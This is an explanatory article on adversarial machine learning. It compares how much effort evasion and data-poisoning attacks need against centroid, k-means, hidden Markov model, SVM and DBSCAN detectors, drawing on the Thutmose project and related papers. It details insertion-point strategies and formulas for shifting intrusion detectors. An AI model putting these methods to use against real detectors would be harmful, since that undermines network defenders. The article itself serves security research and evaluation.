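# Measuring how much effort it takes to make different kinds of classifier err

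## What counts as effort when an attacker tries to fool a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. An email filter separates spam from legitimate mail, and an intrusion detector separates attacks from ordinary network traffic. Most classifiers today learn their sorting rule from examples, called training data, and the theory behind them usually assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as those examples. Someone who wants spam delivered or an intrusion overlooked can break that assumption by disguising the input or tampering with the examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them.

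Almost any classifier will err if an attacker can change enough, so it is more useful to ask how much change that takes. Adversarial effort is the least an attacker must do, measured in a stated unit, to cause a stated error. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues hoped that measuring the effects of attacks would let people compare the security of learning algorithms. The comparison here is between classifier families, which are groups of classifiers that share a form of decision rule and a way of learning it.

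### Features, scores and boundaries

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that describe the input, such as how often each word occurs in a message or how bright each pixel of an image is. An input with *d* features is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The classifier computes a score from that point and compares it with a threshold to reach an answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as a case study. SpamBayes combines the scores of single words into one score per message. It has two thresholds, so it can give three answers: spam, not spam and unsure.

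The decision boundary is the set of points in feature space where the classifier's answer changes. An anomaly detector learns only what normal inputs look like and flags everything else, so its boundary encloses the normal region. The anomaly threshold is the score at which flagging starts. Loosening it reduces false alarms but also moves the boundary closer to the attacks outside it, which changes any measurement of effort.

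### How each family decides

The centroid detector, which has the simplest rule, averages the training points into one centre and flags any input whose distance from that centre exceeds the threshold. A k-means detector groups the training points into K clusters, each with its own centre, and measures an input's distance from the nearest one only. BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a study for the US Air Force that counted the training points an attacker must insert, used the centroid detector as its baseline.

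A two-class support vector machine draws a flat boundary between two kinds of training example and places it so that the gap to the nearest examples, the margin, is as wide as possible. Its rule is sign(*w*·*x* + *b*), where the learned weights *w* set the boundary's tilt and *b* sets its position. When no flat boundary separates the classes well, a kernel function can compute how similar two inputs would be after a mapping into a richer space, without carrying out the mapping. A flat boundary in that space can be curved in the original one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains that only the training points on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, affect the learned boundary.

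The one-class support vector machine does the same job using only normal examples. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues look for a function that is positive on a simple region holding most of the data and negative elsewhere. The method uses a kernel to map the data into a new space and separates them from the origin there. Weinstein (2009) points out in *Support Vector Novelty Detection* that, with the common Gaussian kernel, under which similarity decreases with distance, this amounts to finding the smallest ball around most of the mapped points. The method is therefore related to the centroid detector.

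Hidden Markov models score sequences, such as the bytes of a network packet. Each model has a set of hidden states, a probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a probability of emitting each visible symbol from each state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, illustrate this with a diary of ice creams eaten per day, where the hidden states are hot and cold weather. The probability of eating 3, 1 and 3 ice creams on three successive days, summed over all eight possible weather histories, is about 0.029. A detector built on such a model flags sequences whose probability is too low.

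A nearest-neighbour rule keeps the whole training set. It finds the K training points closest to the input and takes a majority vote among their labels. When K = 1, the input gets the label of its closest neighbour.

Each branching point in a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a value. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, adds up the leaf values from many trees. With two classes, the sign of the sum gives the predicted class.

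A neural network passes the features through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. A final step, the softmax, turns the results into a positive number for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest number.

These differences affect how an attacker can search for an error. A neural network's scores generally change a little when the input changes a little, so an attacker with access to the network can follow the slope towards the boundary. The answers from trees and nearest-neighbour rules stay constant and then jump, so attacks that rely on slopes do not directly apply to them.

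### Evasion, poisoning and the kinds of error

Evasion means causing an error by changing the input that a trained classifier judges. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". Poisoning means causing an error by adding to or changing the data a classifier learns from. Huang and colleagues describe a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts filtering out legitimate mail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes the two by timing, with poisoning at the training stage and evasion once the model is in use. Some attacks need both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the input.

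Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes that the field still uses.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, as poisoning does. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by probing the classifier or crafting inputs for it; evasion belongs here.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, false alarms included, that the system becomes useless, which is what the dictionary attack aims at. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, where the attacker extracts confidential information.
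- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set of them, while an indiscriminate attacker will settle for any error of a general kind. The original taxonomy treats this as a continuous scale.

The axes matter for measurement because they determine which error the attacker must cause. An attacker who is content with any missed intrusion can pick the easiest one, so an indiscriminate attack never takes more effort than a targeted attack on the same system with the same means. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report separate results for the easiest wrong class, a random wrong class and the hardest one. They also note that the easiest case can mislead because, if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the other 20% of inputs require no change.

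A statement of effort also has to include what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and at most sees its answers to submitted inputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its learned parameters. Both BAE Systems and Carlini and Wagner assume full knowledge, as a worst case. Carlini and Wagner argue that this is reasonable because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the original, which is known as transfer. Still, a white-box figure leaves out the effort of getting the knowledge.

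### The units

When features are numerical, researchers usually measure the effort of evasion as distance. They may count the features changed, take the straight-line distance between the old and new points, or record the largest change to any one feature. These measures can disagree. Making every pixel in an image very slightly brighter is a large change by the first measure but a tiny one by the third. Carlini and Wagner use all three but consider none a perfect measure of how similar two images look to people.

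Text, byte strings and other sequences call for counting edits. Turning "cheap" into "che4p" takes one substitution.

Poisoning effort is the number of data points, called insertion points, that the attacker adds to the training set. Some papers report the count and others the share of the training set, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Fifty insertion points are about 5% of a training set of 1,000 and about 0.05% of a set of 100,000.

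A black-box attacker may be limited mainly by the number of queries, where a query is one input submitted to see the classifier's answer. The number needed depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. Barreno and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the type of boundary could need a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen queries.

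Computation is a less stable measure of effort, because the amount needed falls whenever someone finds a better algorithm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) splits the search for the smallest successful change into many optimisation problems. With a data set of 6,000 points, a commercial solver took 20 seconds on just one of these problems, while the paper's own method solved all of them in 3 seconds. The faster method cut the computing time, but the smallest change that would fool the classifier stayed the same size.

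The remaining kinds of effort, human time and money, are probably the ones real attackers care about most and experiments record least. Biggio and colleagues describe effort in terms of time, skills and resources, and image spam shows why. In 2006 spammers began putting their text in pictures to get past filters that read only text. The pictures took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send, which limited how many a spammer could send. Image spam later declined, and the extra time and bandwidth may have been one reason, although Biggio and colleagues call the exact cause debatable.

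### A worked example

For example, a centroid detector might use a single feature, with its centre at 0 and a threshold of 2, so that it accepts every value from −2 to 2. The attacker wants it to accept the target point, an input with the value 3.

To evade the detector, the attacker changes the input from 3 to 2. That costs 1 unit of distance.

To poison the detector, the attacker leaves the input at 3 and moves the centre from 0 to 1, so the accepted range ends at 3. Suppose the detector learned from 100 points whose average is 0, recomputes the average when new data arrive, and admits only new points it currently accepts. The attacker then does best by inserting points at 2, and 100 of them, all inserted before a single retraining, bring the average to 1.

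Evasion takes a change of 1 unit and this poisoning attack takes 100 inserted points, but the two figures have no common unit, so they don't show that poisoning is a hundred times harder. If the operator recorded the same feature in thousandths of the old unit, the evasion distance would become 1,000 and the number of inserted points would stay the same. If the original training set had been twice as large, this attack would have needed 200 points and the distance would still be 1. Which attack is easier depends on facts outside the detector. An attacker cannot use evasion if the intrusion only works with the value 3, and cannot use poisoning if their traffic never reaches the training set.

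### Upper and lower bounds

The figure of 100 also describes only one attack, and a better one might need fewer points. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimum effort. A lower bound requires a proof that no possible attack can succeed with less effort than the bound.

In the example, the attacker needs fewer points when adding them one at a time. If the detector retrains after every new point, the attacker can place each one at the edge of the current accepted range, which moves outwards, and 66 points are enough. Barreno and colleagues proved that when the attacker supplies all the new data, shifting a detector of this kind takes at least *N*(*e*^*D* − 1) insertion points, where *N* is the number of initial training points and *D* is the required shift of the centre divided by the threshold distance. Here *D* is one half, which gives about 0.65*N*, or 65 points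 for *N* = 100. The true minimum under those rules is therefore 65 or 66.

For evasion the quantity of interest is the minimal perturbation, the smallest change to an input, under a stated distance, that changes the classifier's answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write it as

*r*\* = min ‖δ‖ such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*,

where *x* is the input, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and ‖δ‖ the size of the change δ. Any attack that works supplies some δ, and *r*\* can be no larger than its size. A verification algorithm works from the other side and proves that no change below a certain size alters the answer.

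How close the upper and lower bounds come depends on the type of classifier. For a single decision tree, Chen and colleagues find *r*\* exactly and quickly. Each leaf corresponds to a box in feature space, so the algorithm measures the distance to every box with a different answer and takes the smallest. For the nearest-neighbour rule with K = 1, Wang and colleagues show that the upper and lower bounds meet at the true value, and that the computation takes only polynomial time. The exact problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles and common neural networks, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. Verifiers for large networks therefore compute a guaranteed radius smaller than the true one, which is less precise but faster. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes this trade-off as the practical course.

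Showing that family A takes more effort to fool than family B on a given input requires a lower bound for A that is higher than an upper bound for B. Two upper bounds are not enough, because the higher one may only reflect a weaker attack. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this problem with defensive distillation, which trains a second neural network on the softened outputs of a first. The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their three new attacks succeeded on every image they tried against networks trained with the same defence.

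## How many training points must be inserted before a detector accepts an anomaly?

In the worked example, an attacker had to insert 66 points before a one-feature centroid detector accepted a value it had flagged. The BAE Systems project Thutmose, which ran from 2013 to 2015, counted the insertions needed for several detectors on larger datasets. Its sponsor, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, was interested in intrusion detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. Normal traffic changes over time, so operators retrain these detectors regularly, often on traffic that has just passed through them. Anyone who can send traffic to the network may therefore also supply training data.

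The project published two papers before its final report. *Evaluating data distribution and drift vulnerabilities of machine learning algorithms* (Nelson, Corbin and Blowers, 2014) applied the method only to hidden Markov models. *Evaluating Model Drift in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015) added the centroid detector, the one-class support vector machine and a working intrusion detector. BAE Systems reprinted both papers in the final report, which added the k-means detector, a second intrusion detector and a comparison of ways to search for insertion points.

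### The measuring loop

The project defined effort as the number of training points an attacker must insert before the detector accepts a particular target point that it used to flag.

1. Draw a random training set and train the detector on it.
2. Find the point that would raise the target's score the most if the detector trained on it too. The current detector must accept this point as normal.
3. Add the point to the training set and retrain.
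4. Score the target again. If the detector still flags it, go back to step 2. Otherwise, record how many points went in.
5. Repeat with fresh random training sets and average the counts.

Step 2 can be written as a formula. Let *x*₀ be the target, *I* the list of points inserted so far, *g*(*x* | *I*) the score of a point *x* once the detector has trained on *I* as well as the original data, and γ the anomaly threshold. A high score here means "normal". The next insertion point is

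*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [*g*(*x*₀ | *I* + *x*) − *g*(*x*₀ | *I*)], subject to *g*(*x* | *I*) > γ.

The loop stops when *g*(*x*₀ | *I*) exceeds γ, and the effort is the number of points in *I*. (The centroid detector's score is a distance, so the signs are reversed.)

The condition after "subject to" represents a detector that learns only from traffic it has not flagged, which forces the attacker to work gradually. Nelson and colleagues also ran the loop without this condition, as if the attacker could write directly to the training database.

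Most of the other assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm, the training data and every score. The detector retrains after every insertion, and in the 2014 runs only the attacker adds data. BAE Systems planned to relax these worst-case conditions in future research.

The loop is also greedy. It takes the best next point each time without planning ahead, so even a perfect search in step 2 might not give the smallest possible total. The count is therefore, in general, an upper bound on the effort needed.

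### Choosing the insertion points

Step 2 is the difficult part, and the project first solved it separately for each kind of detector. For the centroid detector, the best point lies on the line from the centre to the target, at the threshold distance. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) had already set out this strategy, also for an attacker who knows all the training data. For the k-means detector, BAE Systems applied the same rule to the cluster centre nearest the target.

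A hidden Markov model's scores depend heavily on how often each symbol occurs in the training set. The method for these models builds a sequence from symbols that are common in the target and rare in the training data. If the detector flags the sequence, the method replaces symbols one at a time with the most common training symbol until the detector accepts it.

The project used a Gaussian kernel for the one-class support vector machine, so a point's score depends mostly on its distance from the support vectors, the training points that shape the boundary. The method starts at the support vector nearest the target and moves towards the target, stopping just before the detector would flag the point. An alternative method searched for a point on the boundary in the kernel's feature space. It failed because the new point did not become a support vector after retraining, so inserting it had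 no real effect.

Only the centroid rule came with a proof that it was optimal. BAE Systems described the methods for hidden Markov models and support vector machines as near-optimal, based on reasoning about the algorithms and on trial runs.

Working out a method for each detector takes time and expertise, so the project also tried general-purpose searches. These propose a candidate point, retrain the detector with it, and use the change in the target's score to propose better candidates. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates through the feature space, drawing each one towards the best positions found so far. Genetic algorithms combine and mutate the most successful candidates. The Nelder-Mead method keeps a small cluster of candidates and repeatedly replaces the worst one. Simulated annealing takes random steps and sometimes accepts a worse point early on to avoid getting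 stuck. All four can be used on almost any detector, but they have to retrain it many times.

The searches' success also depended on their objective. When BAE Systems set them to maximise the target's score, the anomaly threshold often rose almost as fast, and the detector kept flagging the target. Setting them to close the gap between score and threshold worked better, although many of the points they found helped mainly by lowering the threshold.

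### Results on colours

The first experiments used colours, each made up of three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue content. Normal colours came from a bell curve with a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 30. The targets were green-yellow (173, 255, 47) and goldenrod (255, 193, 37), which both contain the value 255, more than four standard deviations from the mean. The project used this toy data because it is quick to process and easy to picture.

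The hidden Markov model treated each colour as a sequence of three symbols and flagged any colour with a probability below 9 × 10⁻⁹. Before any insertions, green-yellow averaged about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ and goldenrod about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². Nelson and colleagues used a particle swarm to search for points to insert. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, so they could state the effort as a percentage of that set. Green-yellow took 0.37% and goldenrod 0.73%, rising to 0.62% and 1.10% when the inserted points themselves had to pass as normal. For 10,000 training points, that is about 37 and 73 insertions without this requirement, and 62 and 110 with it.

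The filter multiplies the effort by about 1.7 for green-yellow and 1.5 for goldenrod, although Nelson and colleagues say in one place that it nearly doubles the effort and in another that it at least doubles it. The filtered figures average only five runs for each training-set size, compared with ten for the unfiltered ones.

The filtered figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. If the value 255 never occurs in the training set, the model is likely to give any colour containing it a probability of zero. The attacker then can't introduce the value, because the filter rejects every point that contains it. Nelson and colleagues dropped the training sets on which the target started at zero, so the averages cover only the sets on which the attack could start. This may have excluded many sets. The median starting score of both targets was zero until the training set reached about 24,000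 points, so at smaller sizes at least half of the random draws were dropped. The filter blocks the attack completely on those sets, so a ratio of 1.7 or 1.5 understates the filter's effect.

The proportional growth fits another measurement in the same paper, where the maximum effect of a single insertion on the target's score was inversely proportional to the size of the training set. If each point has half the effect, the attacker needs about twice as many. For the centroid detector, the same growth follows from a formula. The 2015 paper also found linear growth for the centroid detector and the one-class support vector machine. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) counted the poisoning points needed against autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals and flag whatever they reproduce badly. That count also depended strongly on the size of the training set, and it grew almost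 linearly with the amplitude of the attack signal.

BAE Systems concluded that a large training set is a defence, but that defenders must weigh it against the cost of collecting the data and training on it. A large set helps against an attacker who can insert only a limited number of points. It helps much less against one who supplies a steady share of the traffic, because the share needed to make the detector accept an anomaly stays about the same as the set grows.

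The 2015 paper compared three families on the same two colours, using the method designed for each. The one-class support vector machine was much easier to shift than the centroid detector, and the counts for the three families were so far apart that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. Across many other target colours, the centroid detector took more effort the further the colour lay from the centre, and the hidden Markov model took more effort the less probable the colour was at the start. The pattern for the support vector machine was weaker, partly because many of its starting scores rounded to zero.

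The number of points needed also depends on how the operator configures the detector, so a single figure for the centroid detector applies to only one configuration. The project tested four configurations of it, with the threshold either fixed or reset to keep a given percentage of the training data inside it, and with new points either replacing old ones or joining a growing set. The attacker needed the most effort against a fixed threshold with a growing set.

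### How the search method changes the count

For its final report, BAE Systems compared the methods of finding insertion points. The training set had 1,000 colours, the target was green-yellow, and the filter was on. The table gives the number of insertions each method needed. The "faster genetic" column is for a genetic algorithm that saves time by reusing the results of earlier, similar candidates.

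| Detector | Method designed for it | Genetic | Faster genetic | Nelder-Mead | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 545 | 683 | 604 | 839 | 578 |
| Hidden Markov model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| K-means | 13 | 161 | 360 | 180 | 13 |

No general search beat the method designed for the detector. The choice of method hardly mattered on the hidden Markov model. On k-means, the faster genetic algorithm used almost 28 times as many points as the 13 needed, and it ran for about 32 hours, while the designed method took just over half a second. Simulated annealing found the 13-point attack in about 16 minutes.

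The choice of search also affects comparisons between detectors. With the designed methods, the centroid detector takes about 42 times as many insertions as k-means. With only the faster genetic algorithm, the counts would have been 604 against 360, and the two detectors would have seemed fairly similar. *Can't Boil This Frog* also found that a more elaborate search can do worse. Its simpler attack inserts signals that change step by step from the normal signal into the attack signal. An attack that optimised the points mathematically reached the same attack sizes but sometimes needed more points.

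The large differences between the detectors probably depend a lot on what an insertion has to change. To shift the centroid detector, the attacker must move an average over 1,000 points. Each k-means centre is an average over only its own cluster, so it moves more easily, and the nearest one may already be closer to the target. The hidden Markov model treats 254 and 255 as separate symbols, regardless of how close they are numerically. If a value occurs once among 1,000 colours, six insertions containing it raise its count to seven, which can multiply the probability of any colour that includes it.

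Those six insertions are 0.6% of the training set, close to the 0.62% average from the 2014 paper. By that paper's reasoning, the 1,000 colours presumably happened to include the value 255, since the attack would otherwise have failed. BAE Systems gives no false-alarm rates for the three detectors, so some of the gap between 545 and 6 may come from how strict each threshold was. The comparison also leaves out the one-class support vector machine, which makes it harder to judge the searches that later failed against that type of detector on network traffic.

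### Hidden Markov models on network traffic

The project next turned to intrusion detectors that other researchers had built. The first, SuStorID, crashed too often during training to be used in automated runs. The second, HMMPayl, worked after some repairs to its code.

*HMMPayl* (Ariu and Giacinto, 2010) examines the payload, the part of a network packet that carries the data. It slides a window along the payload and treats each group of consecutive bytes in the window as a short sequence. Several hidden Markov models score every sequence, each model averages its scores over the payload, and a simple rule combines the averages. The averaging probably helps a poisoner, because a payload can include a few bytes the models have hardly seen and still pass if the rest is ordinary, whereas one unseen value was enough to ruin a colour.

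BAE Systems trained HMMPayl on the DARPA 1999 data, a public collection of simulated network traffic to and from an air force base, and ran three tests with the method designed for hidden Markov models.

The first test used a seven-packet attack on Microsoft's web server software. The loop continued until the detector accepted all seven packets. The number of insertions again grew linearly with the size of the training set, averaging 0.486% of that size.

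The second tested each payload in the same collection of attacks separately, with 15,000 training points. None needed more than 15 insertions, or 0.1% of the training points. The researchers then noticed that the payloads were very similar and that many consisted mostly of the same two bytes repeated, which leaves little for the detector to learn before it accepts them.

The third test used a newer and more varied collection of attacks and 500 training points. Some payloads needed only 1 insertion, but the median was 21 (4.2% of the training set), the mean was 36.5 (7.3%) and the maximum was 254 (50.8%). In that worst case, the attacker supplied about a third of the detector's final training data.

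The hardest payload in the third test took far more insertions than the hardest in the second, even though the training set was thirty times smaller. If effort is proportional to training-set size, the difference must come from the attacks. But BAE Systems changed the attacks and the training-set size together, so the small training set may also have had a separate effect. The 0.486% figure comes from one attack and should not be treated as a property of HMMPayl. The variation between payloads also matters because an intruder with several ways in can choose a payload that needs only one insertion.

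Researchers had long criticised the DARPA data as outdated. BAE Systems replied that the criticism mostly concerns using the data to measure how accurately a detector finds intrusions, and that Thutmose only needed some normal traffic and an attack that the detector flagged. This is a fair defence of the method but a weaker one of the percentages, because the number of insertions depends on which bytes are rare in normal traffic and on where the threshold lies, and both depend on the traffic. Ariu and Giacinto found real traffic from two universities harder to model than the DARPA data, so counts on real traffic could be higher or lower.

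### McPAD: a robust detector or a failed search?

McPAD, the other intrusion detector that the project tested in earnest, combines several one-class support vector machines. Perdisci, Gu and Lee had proposed a design of this kind in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*. Each machine counts pairs of bytes that lie a set distance apart in the payload, and the distance differs from machine to machine. A clustering step reduces the 65,536 possible pairs to a smaller set of features (160 by default in McPAD). Perdisci and colleagues wanted to make evasion harder, since a disguised attack has to look normal to several models at once, but they did not design the system to resist poisoning.

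BAE Systems couldn't get McPAD to accept an attack. The method that had worked for support vector machines on colours did not shift the detector as intended on network data. The general searches often raised the target's score, but the threshold rose by as much or more. The researchers had only limited success even when they replaced the ensemble with a single support vector machine. They wrote that McPAD's methods appear relatively secure against this kind of poisoning, and that they had not resolved the problem. On colours, the one-class support vector machine had been much easier to shift than the centroid detector.

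One explanation is that McPAD really is robust. In the design that Perdisci and colleagues describe, training sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction of the training points falls outside the boundary. An insertion that raises all the scores will tend to raise the threshold too, so the attacker has to raise the target's score relative to the others. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the one-class support vector machine in the colour experiments also learned its boundary by separating a chosen fraction of the training data from the origin.

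The number may depend on the width of the detector's kernel. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) poisoned a one-class support vector machine that judged web traffic by how often each byte value occurred. To a training set of 20,000 legitimate packets, they added samples with the same byte frequencies as real intrusions. With a narrow kernel, detection deteriorated quickly and was worse than with a wide kernel once attack samples made up about 1% of the training set. With the wide kernel, detection barely changed until they made up more than 30%. A narrow kernel creates a separate region of acceptance around each training point, including the attacker's, while a wide kernel smooths out the effect of individual points.

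The same family can therefore be fragile or robust depending on one setting, and McPAD may have used a robust one. This is a guess, because BAE Systems gives no kernel width for either set of experiments. The two attacks also differ in that Biggio, Fumera and Roli wanted the detector to miss intrusions in general, and their inserted samples did not have to get past the current detector first.

The other explanation is that an effective attack existed and the project failed to find it. BAE Systems says that its method for support vector machines did not carry over well from bell-curve data to other kinds. The general searches also did poorly on k-means, where, with only three features, three of the four needed at least 12 times as many points as the best attack. McPAD has many more features, and long searches on network data were hardly practical. A genetic algorithm run against HMMPayl with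 just 200 training packets took about 26 hours to find 5 insertion points.

The failed attempts provide neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effort needed to poison McPAD, so they don't decide between these explanations or justify ranking McPAD above HMMPayl. Weak attacks cause the same problem for many systems besides McPAD. A simple test, inserting copies of the target itself with the filter switched off, would have helped. If McPAD still flagged the target after a large number of copies, that would be good evidence of robustness. If a few copies were enough, the learning algorithm would be easy to poison, and McPAD's apparent security would come from the filter or from the weakness of the search.

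## Can the number of inserted points be predicted in advance?

BAE Systems counted insertions by running attacks, so each count describes one attack on one target. An operator would rather know in advance how many points an attacker will need. A short calculation gives this number for the centroid detector. For other detectors, researchers have estimated it using assumptions about the data, and have proved that a certain number of insertions cannot change the result.

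### Deriving the centroid count

Suppose the detector has *n* training points and a fixed threshold *r*, and the target point lies at distance *d* > *r* from the centre. The detector will accept the target once the centre has moved *d* − *r* towards it. As before, the attacker does best by placing each inserted point at distance *r* from the current centre, directly towards the target.

Adding a point to an average moves the average by the distance to that point divided by the new number of points. The first insertion therefore moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *k* insertions the centre has moved

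*r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *k*)] ≈ *r* × ln(1 + *k*/*n*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting this equal to *d* − *r* and solving for *k* gives

*k* ≈ *n* × (exp((*d* − *r*)/*r*) − 1).

Some detectors keep the training set at a fixed size by dropping an old point whenever a new one arrives. If the dropped point has an average position, every insertion moves the centre by *r*/*n*, and the attacker needs

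*k* ≈ *n* × (*d* − *r*)/*r*.

With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 1.435*r*, the growing set takes about 545 insertions and the fixed-size set 435. BAE Systems also counted 545 for green-yellow, which fits the formula if the threshold was about 110 colour units. The difference between the two sets grows with the target's distance. A target at 1.1*r* takes about 105 insertions with the growing set and 100 with the fixed-size set, while a target at 3*r* takes about 6,400 and 2,000.

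In both formulas, *n* appears only as a multiplier of a quantity that depends on the target's distance and the threshold, because each training point has a weight of about 1/*n* in the average. This explains the linear growth that BAE Systems measured for this detector. Whatever the size of the original training set, the number of inserted points equals 54.5% of it in the first case and 43.5% in the second.

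### An attacker who controls only part of the traffic

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov prove that no attacker can do better than these formulas if the detector must accept every inserted point. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found the bound for the growing set in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov prove it differently. Kloft and Laskov concentrate on sets of fixed size because a detector that never discards old points adapts poorly to changing traffic.

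The choice of which point to drop gives little protection. Dropping a random point shifts the centre by the same amount on average as dropping one of average position, and dropping the oldest point is no safer. Dropping the point nearest to the new one makes the two nearly cancel out, but in simulations with 100 training points the centre still moved in proportion to the number of insertions, and faster when the data had more features. Kloft and Laskov attacked this version with real web requests and 20 exploits, and had to overwrite at most 35% of the 250 training points.

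All of this assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest is legitimate traffic centred on the original average. The attacker's points push the centre towards the target, and the legitimate points pull it back more strongly the further it has moved. The two forces balance when the centre has moved, on average, by

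*r* × ν/(1 − ν).

If the target requires a larger shift than this, the attack fails on average, no matter how long it continues. The table applies Kloft and Laskov's formula to the example above, with a fixed-size set of 1,000 points and a target at 1.435*r*.

| Attacker's share of new points | Insertions needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 435 |
| 50% | 571 |
| 40% | 704 |
| 31% | about 1,550 |
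| 30% | no number is enough |

This bound assumes that the detector keeps learning from all legitimate traffic. In practice, as the accepted region moves, some legitimate points fall outside it and the detector rejects them, which raises the attacker's share of the accepted points. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops the learning and restores an earlier centre when the false-alarm rate passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who controls 10% of the traffic, the largest average shift rises only from 0.111*r* to 0.117*r*.

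To test the prediction, they measured how far each of the 20 exploits lay outside the boundary and calculated the smallest share of traffic that could get it accepted. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and were low because all 20 exploits lay within 0.18*r* of the boundary. The highest share was for an exploit against Microsoft's web server. In simulation, that attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. This strongly supports the formula, although they simulated only one exploit.

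### Estimates for three other detectors

An operator can't measure the distance to an attack that hasn't happened yet. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019), a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, treats this as a risk analysis problem. It aims to estimate the expected minimum number of insertion points from the general distribution of the data and of likely attacks, without knowing the particular target.

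The attacker in the thesis has one anomalous point and cannot alter it. A thief with a stolen credit card, for example, wants to make a large purchase and gains nothing by spending less. The attacker can create fake points and knows either the whole training set or only its distribution and the detector's settings. Unlike the attackers in the centroid formulas, this one doesn't need the current detector to accept the fake points. Bhargava's counts are therefore more like those Nelson and colleagues obtained without a filter.

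**DBSCAN** is a clustering method that looks for dense regions. It treats a point as part of a cluster's core if at least *m* points lie within a radius *h* of it, and it extends the cluster to everything within reach of a core point. Points outside every cluster are anomalies. The attacker builds a bridge of fake points from the nearest cluster to the target. Every stretch of length 2*h* needs about *m* points, so a gap of width *g* takes

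*m* × *g*/(2*h*), with the fraction rounded up.

If *m* is 30 and the gap is four times the radius, the bridge needs 60 points. Bhargava then subtracts the number of normal points that probably lie in the gap already, assuming that distances from the cluster's centre follow a bell curve.

**Local outlier factor** compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A point in a much sparser spot than its neighbours gets a high score and counts as an anomaly. If the method looks at 20 neighbours, the attacker can always succeed by surrounding the target with 20 fake points. The estimated number of fake points needed is 20 minus the number of normal points expected to lie close enough to help.

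**The one-class support vector machine** has a setting that caps the fraction of training points left outside its boundary. This setting is also written ν, but it is unrelated to the share of traffic above. The attacker adds points that are more anomalous than the target. Because only a limited number of points can be left outside, the boundary moves outwards until it includes the target. The estimated number of insertions is ν × *n*, minus the number of normal points expected to lie further out than the target. With *n* = 700 training points and ν = 0.02, the attacker needs at most about 14 insertions.

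Bhargava tested the estimates on five public datasets: two of network intrusions, one of credit card fraud, one of thyroid disease and one of measurements from Yahoo's services. The older intrusion dataset supplied five types of attack. Each test used ten target points for each type of attack, usually with 700 normal points for training.

On average, the attacker needed to add about 6% of the training set for DBSCAN. For local outlier factor, the attacker needed 7.6 points, which Bhargava gives as 1.4% of the training data, although 7.6 is 1.1% of the 700 training points. Two attacks were tried on the one-class support vector machine. The one that needed fewer points took 0.76%, or between 3 and 9 points depending on the kernel, and the other, which was simpler and needed less computation, took 1.22%.

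Bhargava plots the estimates next to these measured counts and calls them comparable, but does not quantify the difference. For DBSCAN, the two agree only after subtracting the normal points already in the gap, because the formula for the bridge alone overstates the effort. The measured counts are upper bounds, so an estimate close to them predicts only how well those particular attacks will do.

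Each formula contains a number that the operator chooses, so we can't conclude that DBSCAN is inherently eight times as hard to poison as a one-class support vector machine. Bhargava set *m* to 30, the number of neighbours to 20 and ν to between 0.01 and 0.08. In the tests, raising ν alone increased the number of insertions the support vector machine withstood, but raising ν also makes the machine reject more normal data.

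Most of the attacks also lowered the false-alarm rate, because the enlarged boundary took in normal points that the detector used to reject. For one attack type against DBSCAN, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.4%. Such an attack would not trigger Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which stops learning when false alarms rise. The safeguard works for the centroid detector because that detector's accepted region has a fixed size, so moving the region leaves out some normal points.

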